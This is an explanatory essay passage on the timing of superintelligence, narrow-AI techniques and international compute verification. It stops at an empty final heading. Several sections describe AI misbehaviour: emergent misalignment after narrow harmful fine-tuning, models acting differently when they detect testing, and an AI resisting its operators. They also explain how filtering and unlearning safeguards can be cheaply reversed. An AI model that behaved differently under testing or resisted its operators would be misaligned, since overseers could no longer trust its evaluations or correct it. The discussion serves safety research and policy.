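If superintelligence would bring cures sooner, some people will die because of a delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about the technology, considers these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient, but the disease will if left untreated, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

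His simplest model considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that age, about 0.07% of people die each year, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy when:

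(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If narrow tools could supply ten of those years, it would fall to 17%. Narrow tools make little difference if superintelligence would give people 1,400 years. Even if they doubled the remaining lifespan to 80 years, the highest acceptable risk would only fall from 97% to 94%.

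Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research is lowering the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, while 2.5% of people die each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of surviving the launch from 50% to 55%, which easily outweighs the deaths. The gains shrink as the risk falls, and after about nine years the deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the benefit of lower risk. In most of Bostrom's own cases, the best delay is also less than ten years. It is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longer for people who care less about the distant future, since they put less value on the extra centuries.

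For many of these cases, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full use. This is very different from stopping before AGI and building narrow tools. His approach also assumes that developers can control a finished system during the pause.

One objection is that the model counts only people alive now, although extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately. In a note with the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that anyone choosing the best timeline overall would have to consider other important factors. A possible reply to the objection is that voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. His model is therefore a useful guide to what some people may want, but it doesn't show that they would be right to take the risk.

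The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can agree to an operation that endangers only the patient, but a company that builds superintelligence would put everyone at risk without their agreement. A healthy 20-year-old has less reason to hurry than an 80-year-old with cancer, and the average life expectancy does not show this conflict.

Some older people would also prefer to wait. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, thinks the AI race threatens his chances of living to 65. He reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading is only partly fair, because in Bostrom's model, years of delay are best when the risk is high and safety research is making progress.

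### What a year's delay would cost

A simple example shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk from superintelligence to make up for the deaths it would allow. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay would then lead to 30 million more deaths, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would cause 8.2 billion. In expectation, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of that catastrophe by 30 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.63%.

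Narrow medical tools would save some of the people who would otherwise die waiting for cures from superintelligence, so they reduce the number of deaths a delay would cause. The expected number is also lower because superintelligence might not produce those cures.

| Invented case | Expected lives lost in a year's delay | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths | 30 million | 0.37 points |
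| Narrow tools would prevent half of those deaths anyway | 15 million | 0.18 points |
| No help from narrow tools, and a 50% chance that superintelligence brings the cures | 15 million | 0.18 points |
| Narrow tools prevent half, and a 50% chance that superintelligence prevents the rest | 7.5 million | 0.09 points |

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If two years cut the risk of everyone dying from 10% to 5%, the delay would save 410 million lives on average and lose 60 million. But the reduction in risk depends on how people use the time. Amodei argues that developers and governments can change the probability of disaster through their choices. A pause that stopped only the most careful companies might not reduce the risk, and could increase it.

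The example leaves out future generations. If they were counted, a much smaller cut in risk would justify delay. It also counts all deaths equally, although many of the people who die each year are old. If each prevented death gave someone ten more years, while a catastrophe took 40 years from the average person, the break-even figure in the first row would fall from 0.37 to 0.09 points. The example also omits some benefits of moving faster. Superintelligence might relieve non-fatal illnesses or help to prevent other disasters, such as a pandemic.

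A longer ban also means more deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. If the yearly figures stayed the same, a 30-year ban would have to cut the risk by about 11 percentage points to break even, or by 5.5 points if narrow tools prevented half of those deaths.

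## Can AI be kept narrow, and is narrow AI safe?

Developers can build narrow AI by training a system only on data from one field. Turning a general model into a narrow one is harder, because its skills are tangled together and anyone with the weights can often restore skills the developer removed. In experiments with small models, restoring them cost less than $100. Narrow AI is less likely than general AI to escape human control, but people can still use it to cause great harm, and countries can still race to build it.

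### Five ways to make a system narrow

The most direct way to keep AI narrow is to train a system from scratch on one kind of data, as was done with AlphaFold. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) explains that this sets a firm limit, because a system can't use information that is missing from both its training data and what people later give it. For example, nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from physics data that contained no language. But this method requires a large dataset, which few fields have.

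The other methods begin with a general model or with the data for one.

| Method | What the developer does | Main cost | How easily others can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one field | Uses only data from that field | A large dataset, and some skills may be out of reach | With difficulty, because they must teach a new subject from nothing |
| Filter the data | Removes an unwanted subject before training | A new training run, and some loss in related subjects | By training the model on the missing subject, which is cheap for small models |
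| Distil one skill | Trains a small model to copy a large one on one task | The large model has to exist first | Depends on what else the small model learned |
| Prune | Deletes parts of a general model, then retrains the rest on one task | The large model has to exist first | Unwanted skills can survive and return with training |
| Unlearn | Trains a finished model to fail on an unwanted subject | Little computing, but possible damage to related knowledge | Very easily, often with brief retraining |

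Filtering and unlearning usually remove one subject from a general model and leave the rest. They could take virology out of a chatbot, but they wouldn't turn it into a program that only reads mammograms. They are therefore more useful against misuse than against loss of control.

Distillation and pruning can produce smaller, more specialised models, but these depend on a general model that somebody has already built.

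### Why some skills seem to need broad training

Tegmark, who wants companies to build tool AI, has helped to show why this may be difficult. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small neural networks on an artificial puzzle. Each network received a string of 64 digits, each a zero or a one, and four switches. Each switch stood for a different group of four digits, and the network had to learn which digits were in each group. If one switch was on, the network had to determine whether that switch's group contained an odd or even number of ones. If all four were on, it had to do the same for all 16 digits together.

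When the researchers trained 40 networks on the four simple tasks and the combined one, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples. Those that succeeded typically needed fewer than 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, none learned it within two billion examples.

The combined task is so hard to learn directly because a network that has found 15 of the 16 digits still does no better than guessing, so it gets no sign of progress until it finds them all. There are almost 500 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that also practises the simple tasks can find each group of four digits separately and then combine the four odd-or-even answers. Networks with a second hidden layer, which can do this combining, learned faster and more reliably than networks with one hidden layer, of which only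 19 out of 40 succeeded.

Something similar may happen in medicine. A model trained only on hospital records might struggle to judge a drug trial if it had never learned arithmetic or how to construct an argument, and most examples of both come from outside medicine. But Michaud and colleagues stress that their puzzle is contrived and many real tasks don't need broad training. A self-driving car, for example, can learn to drive without reading books. Their experiment shows that broad training can be necessary for a narrow skill, but not which medical skills require it.

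### Why skills are hard to cut out cleanly

If a skill needs broad training, a developer could train a general model and then delete its other skills. This is harder when skills share parts of the network, as they often did in the puzzle networks. Michaud and colleagues removed as many neurons (the network's small computing units) as they could while keeping one combined skill. A little retraining often recovered some of a second skill that they had meant to remove. The overlap between skills varied a good deal from one network to another.

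The researchers had more success when they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero unless the wanted skill needed them. They then couldn't recover the unwanted skill, however many neurons they kept. This is encouraging, but the networks were tiny and had only a few skills to separate.

They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to specialise it in the programming language Python. Removing neurons made it worse, but a moderate amount of further training on Python restored its performance. For a given size and amount of data, this worked better than distilling a larger model or training a small one from scratch. Pruning also beat both alternatives at recognising handwritten even digits.

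However, removing neurons at random from the language model worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python, so the model apparently had no distinct set of "Python neurons" to keep. The researchers also didn't test what else their pruned models could do, so these smaller Python models may not have been narrow.

Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow AI depend partly on what makes general models capable. If their ability comes from many separate skills, developers should be able to copy the ones they need. If it comes from a single method of reasoning that works everywhere, a narrow system may never match a general one at the hardest tasks.

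### Leaving subjects out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training text. Software flagged documents by searching for a list of technical terms, and in one version a small AI classifier then reviewed the flagged documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics than unfiltered models did, and performed as well on unrelated ones. They also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, more than ten times as many as models with earlier safeguards.

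In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing data filtering by retraining the model would cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data and enough skill. Filtered models can also use information they are given. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when supplied with a passage containing the answer, so a model with web access could look up what was left out of its training data.

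Filtering can be more precise if it removes individual words and phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing medical content, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, matching an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The word-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal on biology, but was unaffected in more distant subjects.

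A newer method also trains the model to be bad at the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. Their largest model had about a billion parameters. The table shows how many tokens (words or parts of words) of medical text each version of it needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

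| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Undoing suppression took about 20 times as much retraining as undoing document filtering alone, and suppression's advantage grew with model size. But on this measure, an attacker would still need only about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion tokens of text used to train the model. The suppressed model did remain worse at answering medical questions for longer.

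Nobody has shown that these methods would work on the largest models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a model can develop dangerous abilities from harmless data. There is some reason to worry, since Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

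Companies have also had mixed results. In 2025, Anthropic reported that filtering training data had reduced its test models' harmful knowledge without otherwise making them less capable. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, later said the company had not relied on filtering to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons because removing only the most relevant text had little effect, and an effective filter would probably have had to remove a lot of ordinary biology and chemistry. He gave no measurements, so outsiders can't judge how hard Anthropic tried. If he is right, filtering would be least suitable for a medical model, which needs the subjects the filter would remove.

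### Why unlearning often fails

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to a finished model. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that existing methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. Researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and ask about the others. If the model can answer, it must have kept the knowledge, because the retraining didn't supply it. The best unlearning methods had recovery rates above 88%.

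Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a fresh model trained to imitate one that had undergone unlearning learned the wanted skills but not the unwanted ones. They also developed a method that partly scrambles a copy of the model's weights before training the copy to imitate the original. This method is more durable than ordinary unlearning but saves less compute.

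Developers could instead plan for removal from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method in which text on an unwanted subject can change only a reserved group of weights. The developer trains the rest of the network to work without those weights, then sets them to zero. A company could keep both versions and offer the complete one only to trusted researchers. This is harder to do with a model that has already learned the subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move such knowledge into removable parts, but the remaining parts still scored 64.3% on its main measure of the target knowledge, compared with 68.4% for a simpler method.

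### When narrow training changes a general model broadly

Training a general model on one task can also change how it behaves on others. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a general language model. After the researchers trained it further on risky financial advice, its rate of misaligned answers in broader tests rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then cut the misaligned rate to between 20.8% and 24.2% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote.

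One plausible explanation is that a general model has learned from its training text how both careful and reckless people write. Learning to write like a reckless person in general may be easier than learning to be reckless only about money. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues provide some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They found that narrow training shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training and test questions. The effect was broad but uneven, and they could partly predict which answers would go wrong from the model's activity before the narrow training.

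Flawed training in one area is much less likely to cause bad behavior in others if a system was built to be narrow. Training AlphaFold on false protein structures would make its predictions worse, but it couldn't make AlphaFold give dishonest financial advice. Similar training could have that effect on a medical chatbot adapted from a general model, because the chatbot still has the language and knowledge to give such advice.

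Even well-meant medical training may weaken a model's safeguards. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests models in Japanese medical conversations, found that specialised medical models were both less safe and less helpful than general models of similar size. The medical training may have partly erased earlier safety training, but the comparison can't establish this, because the developers may also have spent less effort on safety. A hospital that buys an adapted model should still test how it behaves on questions outside its intended job.

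### Can many narrow tools become a general agent?

Suppose a hospital has separate programs that diagnose patients, choose drugs, order supplies and send messages. If another program coordinates them, the whole system might behave like a general agent even though each tool is narrow.

Drexler replies that his collection of limited services doesn't have to act as a single agent. One program can propose a treatment while a competing program looks for faults in it, and the doctor can consult either. A program that always gives the same output for the same input can't bargain with the others or change its behaviour to serve a shared plan.

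Drexler makes a good case that combining tools need not create an agent, but he doesn't show that people will avoid creating one. He accepts that a broad enough set of services could be used to build AGI, and that somebody will probably do so unless others actively prevent it. He also admits that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services could develop dangerous agent-like behaviour when they interact.

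Whether the combined system stays narrow depends largely on its coordinator. If the hospital uses a fixed script that sends each diagnosis to the drug program, the system can do little that its designers didn't plan. If the hospital instead uses a general language model that chooses its own steps, the system gains that model's broad abilities. Claude's protein-design project used this second kind of coordinator. The objection is therefore strongest when the coordinator is a general agent, but such a system was never narrow.

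### Narrow biological models can still be dangerous

Biological models are often dual use. A model that helps researchers understand viral proteins could help them design a vaccine, but Maiwald and colleagues warn that people could also misuse such models to help design new pathogens. These models are smaller than the leading general ones, and developers usually publish their weights, so they are easy to share and modify.

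Maiwald and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could reduce the danger. They trained protein models of up to three billion parameters with and without data on viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viruses, with a gap that grew with model size, and about as good at most other tasks. Even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance cost no more than about $80 in computing time, given access to the missing data. Filtering a narrow model's training data is therefore a modest obstacle to misuse, and it also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

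Turning a harmful design into a weapon still takes laboratory skills, equipment and materials, none of which a narrow model supplies. Using the model properly also usually takes some expertise. A general agent could reduce the need for that expertise by running the specialised software for a less experienced user. So restricting general agents might reduce some of the danger from narrow biological models, even though the models themselves would be just as capable.

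### An arms race with narrow AI

Military targeting shows that a system can do great harm without being general or autonomous. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and that they knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, up to about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. The officers said they sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a name. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

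As the officers described it, Lavender did one job and left the decision to a person, so it would pass Tegmark's three-property test. The harm came from how the army used it and how little time people spent checking its results.

Countries can also compete to build narrow weapons. A drone can navigate and recognise tanks using AI that has no ability in other fields, such as law or chemistry. In August 2023, the US Department of Defense announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems, including drones, within two years. Its stated purpose was to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

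Such a race puts pressure on both sides to remove human control. If a swarm of drones will arrive in 10 seconds and an officer needs 30 seconds to approve a response, the defender has a strong reason to let software fire without waiting. Its rival then has to plan for an opponent that reacts without human approval. This resembles the commercial pressure towards agents that Gwern describes, but in the military case a mistake could start a war.

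Narrow AI could also destabilize nuclear deterrence. A program that found submarines in sonar and satellite data could make a government fear for its ability to strike back, even if the program weren't generally intelligent. Fearon's doubts about whether anyone could find every submarine would still apply, but an agreement that banned only superintelligence would leave countries free to try.

Countries may find it harder to limit narrow AI weapons than superintelligence. A better targeting program mostly threatens the other side, so fear of a shared catastrophe would do less to restrain either country. The competition is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and governments would need penalties or specific arms-control agreements to limit it.

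### The risks that narrowness reduces

A system trained only on medical images can't write software, copy itself to another computer or persuade a nurse to keep it running. It lacks the skills it would need to resist its operators, which is the main safety advantage of narrow AI. It is also easier to test, because people can list the situations it should handle.

Researchers disagree more about what happens outside those situations. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a specialised model's inability to deal with other subjects is a benefit, because it reduces confident errors on unfamiliar problems. But *RADE* (2026) warns that such a model can be excellent within its field and unreliable just beyond it. For example, a program that reads mammograms might produce a risk score for an image from an unfamiliar machine with no sign that anything was wrong. *RADE* recommends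 defining where people can trust the model, watching for changes in the data and passing difficult cases to a broader model or a person.

| Risk | System trained on one field | General model adapted to one task |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Low if it lacks skills such as programming and persuasion | Depends on its remaining abilities and its permissions |
| Bad behaviour spreading to other tasks | Very limited | Possible, as experiments have shown |
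| Errors on unfamiliar cases | Can be high just outside its field | Handles more kinds of case, but can be confidently wrong |
| Deliberate misuse in its field | Remains | Remains, and the model may also help less skilled users |
| Military competition | Remains | Remains |

An AI system's safety depends as much on which fields it works in as on how many, because a system that only designed better AI would also be narrow in one sense.

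## What would an agreement have to forbid, and who could check it?

An agreement would have to forbid the largest training runs and probably some research too, because better methods let developers build equally capable AI with less computing power. The United States and China would both have to join, and each would need a way to inspect the other's data centres. They could start counting chips and visiting sites with existing methods. Methods for checking what the chips are doing, without exposing commercial or military secrets, would take a few more years to develop.

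### Three proposals

Aguirre's plan, from March 2025, starts with national laws and adds a treaty later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods.

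In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published "Plan A". The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" in the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, gives a longer but unofficial account.

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
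|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Training above 10^27 operations, or running a system above 10^20 operations a second | New training above 10^24 operations, and some research | AI above a ceiling on capability, which rises over time |
| Narrow medical AI | Lighter rules and less liability | Encouraged, with possible exemptions from the limits | General AI expected to find the cures |
| Members | United States and China, then others | United States and China, then others | United States and China, with others as near-observers |
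| Enforcement | Lawsuits, court orders, and chips that need permission to run | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Each side can destroy the other's computing power |
| End | When countries agree to lift the caps | No fixed date | Superintelligence from about 2040 |

### What each proposal would ban

When Aguirre wrote, nobody had trained a model with as many as 10^27 operations. His limit on running speed is also generous, since a system would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach it. Below these caps, the rules would depend on autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers would not need permission to train a system that was strong in only one of these. If it was strong in two, they would have to register it, make a written case that its risks were acceptable, and pay for independent audits. A system strong in all three, which is Aguirre's definition of AGI,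 would need government approval before training and a guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm. His licensing rules would therefore allow AGI under strict conditions, but he expects companies not to pursue it until they can make such a system controllable.

Aguirre would also make AGI developers strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if nobody could show carelessness. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would be liable only if they were at fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and that victims could prove fault one time in five. The company's expected cost is $100 million under strict liability and $20 million under fault-based liability, so it saves $80 million by keeping the system narrow. This incentive is weaker for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could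 sue after human extinction. Aguirre accepts that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale risks, and relies on caps and licences for those.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is far stricter. It caps new training at 10^24 operations, one-thousandth of Aguirre's limit and slightly below what developers used for near-leading models in 2025. Companies could keep running their existing models, but could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further. Any run above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Countries would also have to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into registered facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rules by accident and deliberate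 cheating would be slow.

Plan A sets no permanent limit on AI capability. Companies would train new models in monitored data centres, and from the early 2030s the United States and China would raise the limit together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans. AI companies would also have to be open about "everything but the model weights", as Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios. This would remove much of the reward for racing to find better methods, because rivals would learn about them too.

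### What medical AI could still do

Aguirre classifies AlphaFold as highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous, so its developers could train it freely. They might need approval to release it, depending on the risk. A radiology assistant adapted from a general model could face the stricter rules for systems that are both capable and general. An expert system for virology would face those rules too, even if it were narrow and passive, because of the danger of misuse.

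The draft treaty encourages research on medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Its technical body could exempt medical technology even from the 10^24 cap, though the United States or China could veto this. Some narrow tools would need the exemption. For example, ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train.

Medical tools that run on general models would lose more. Microsoft's diagnostic system improved as its underlying models improved, and most of that improvement would stop under the draft treaty, though hospitals could keep using the versions they had. Such tools could improve for longer under Aguirre's much higher cap.

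*Introducing Plan A* describes no separate rule for narrow medical tools. It predicts that general AI will cure diseases, and describes a scenario with cures for cancer in 2035. That date is optimistic, given how long rentosertib is taking. The plan would confine much AI-driven industry to monitored zones, partly because the technology behind a cancer cure might help someone make a biological weapon.

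### Why counting operations isn't enough

Training compute measures how much arithmetic was used to train a model, not how many subjects the model learned. A cap of 10^24 operations would block a large protein model like ESM3 but allow a small chatbot that can discuss almost anything. A low cap would still allow many narrow tools, but only because they tend to be small. Aguirre estimates that training AlphaFold took about 1/100,000 as many operations as training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

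Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they propose limiting compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

A compute cap also becomes less useful as methods improve. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. By the usual way of counting, that is less than a tenth of Aguirre's cap. Aguirre would also count the training of any larger model that a developer used as a teacher, so his totals could be higher.

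In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the operations needed for a given capability fall tenfold in log 10 / log g years. At a sixfold rate, that takes 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The table shows how long it would take before developers could use fewer operations to match a model that needs 10^26 today. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year.

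| Operations needed | Months from now, at sixfold a year | Months from now, at threefold a year | Training time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 200 years |
| 10^25 | 15 | 25 | 20 years |
| 10^24 | 31 | 50 | 2 years |
| 10^23 | 46 | 75 | 10 weeks |

At the faster rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation models within the draft treaty's cap by mid-2029. The trend might slow under a ban, because researchers often use large experiments to find better methods. A single new method could also speed it up suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

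### Lower caps, capability tests and limits on research

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. The head of the draft treaty's technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. But to offset a sixfold annual improvement, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 operations to about 5 × 10^21 within three years. That is below the treaty's current monitoring threshold, and the cap would apply to many more narrow tools. Eventually governments would have to police ordinary computers, a step that Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable.

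Capability tests are closer to what people worry about, and they would let regulators treat a protein model differently from a chatbot. Plan A's rising ceiling depends on these tests. But a model can be tested only after at least some training, when it may already be dangerous, and it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

A possible compromise is to measure pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a model could become much better at programming without any change in its pretraining loss. Loss on ordinary text also doesn't measure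 what a system like AlphaFold can do.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes the ideal as a limit on risk itself, with outside assessors judging whether a company exceeds it. Such a limit would address the danger directly, but the assessors would need time to prepare and could easily do the job badly.

The remaining option is to restrict research. Scher and colleagues would ban work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips. They would also ban research into methods for training across many small sites, because such training could escape monitoring. Modelling by the AI Futures Project supports the idea that limits on training runs do little if research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that delaying a pre-training run by six weeks would delay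 dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

A narrow research ban would be hard to write. A better way to train transformers could help both a chatbot and a protein model, and an official would have to decide whether its inventor may publish it.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Companies would log every job their chips ran, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had good reason to cheat, but nobody has tested this across the industry.

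A proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would move resources in a similar way, but only if automated AI research crossed a risk threshold. The institute says companies would then have incentives to put chips and staff into new applications or safety research. Either scheme could free computing power for medicine, but neither would stop a company from using it for advertising instead.

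### Who would have to join

A pause by the United States alone would be short because China is close behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the two countries paused together, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft treaty therefore gives the two countries joint control and aims to bring in everyone else. Only members could buy AI chips, and they would use them under supervision. Taiwan, the main producer, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

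Plan A offers other countries access to the new AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems create, but no real vote. According to *Introducing Plan A*, China would have a good reason to sign because it is behind and would be better off with an enforced tie than a loss.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that American politicians are unlikely to accept Plan A because it attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up. But Chinese leaders would see a deal that kept the United States ahead as an attempt to hold China down. This objection is strong because better inspections can't settle which country should lead.

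The AI Futures Project has since become less committed to its own plan. In December 2026, Lifland wrote that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. The two countries could then negotiate Plan A or something like the draft treaty. If China insisted on racing, he thought the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

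### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would begin with the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Governments could look for older chips using sales records, satellite images and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. Their proposed treaty would give countries 120 days to register their chips.

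The AI Futures Project estimates that each side could locate 98.5% of the other's existing chips, but the missing 1.5% could still matter. Suppose a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and hides 15,000 of them. If it could connect those chips and run them at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 78 days.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this worry after Anthropic's disclosure. Plan A would publish better algorithms on the assumption that monitored sites held nearly all the chips that could make dangerous use of them. Another user replied that the disclosure covered most of the year's Claude models and that the strongest might have used more. A secret project would also need chips for experiments and for running its agents. The AI Futures Project calculated that such a project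 would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but it did so before Anthropic released its figures.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit the data centres, install cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data very quickly, while a finished model can usually run on much slower connections. A data centre with slower connections could still run a model that answers doctors' questions, but couldn't easily train a new frontier model.

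Before starting a permitted training run, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations. Inspectors could later start from a saved copy of the unfinished model, repeat a short stretch of training and see whether they got the same result. If they didn't, the developer might have used different data or a forbidden method. Data centres could hold medical records or military secrets, so inspectors would need to check the work without taking copies away.

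Better chips could make this less intrusive. Aguirre proposes chips that sign messages with a secret key and stop working unless a regulator regularly renews their permission. The timing of these messages could also show roughly where a chip is. A chip that replies to a message within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

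Secret research is harder to detect because a small team might need only ordinary computers. The draft treaty relies on interviews, spies and whistleblowers, and offers whistleblowers and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, so governments could keep track of many of them. They admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but think an unregulated race would concentrate power even more.

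Another weakness of their inspection system is that the United States or China could block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory. Both are first members of the executive council, which must reach consensus before such an inspection. The other country would still have its satellites and spies, but would have to decide whether a refusal was proof of cheating.

| Task | Methods available now | What needs development |
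|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Sales records, site visits, satellite images | Reliable ways to find small groups of chips |
| Inspect data centres | Inspectors, cameras, power meters, slower cables | Chips that report their use and resist tampering |
| Monitor training | Declarations, saved copies, repeat runs | Checks that don't expose secrets |
| Detect secret research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Reliable ways to find small teams |

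Harack and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that countries could verify some agreements with existing hardware and, with serious effort, could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years. One scheme would add simple monitoring devices to each data centre and send their records to a shared facility that both sides trusted, where software would check the records without revealing them. The AI Futures Project expects similar technology to take one or two years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chips with built-in controls strong enough to resist a government.

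### What would happen to a country that cheated?

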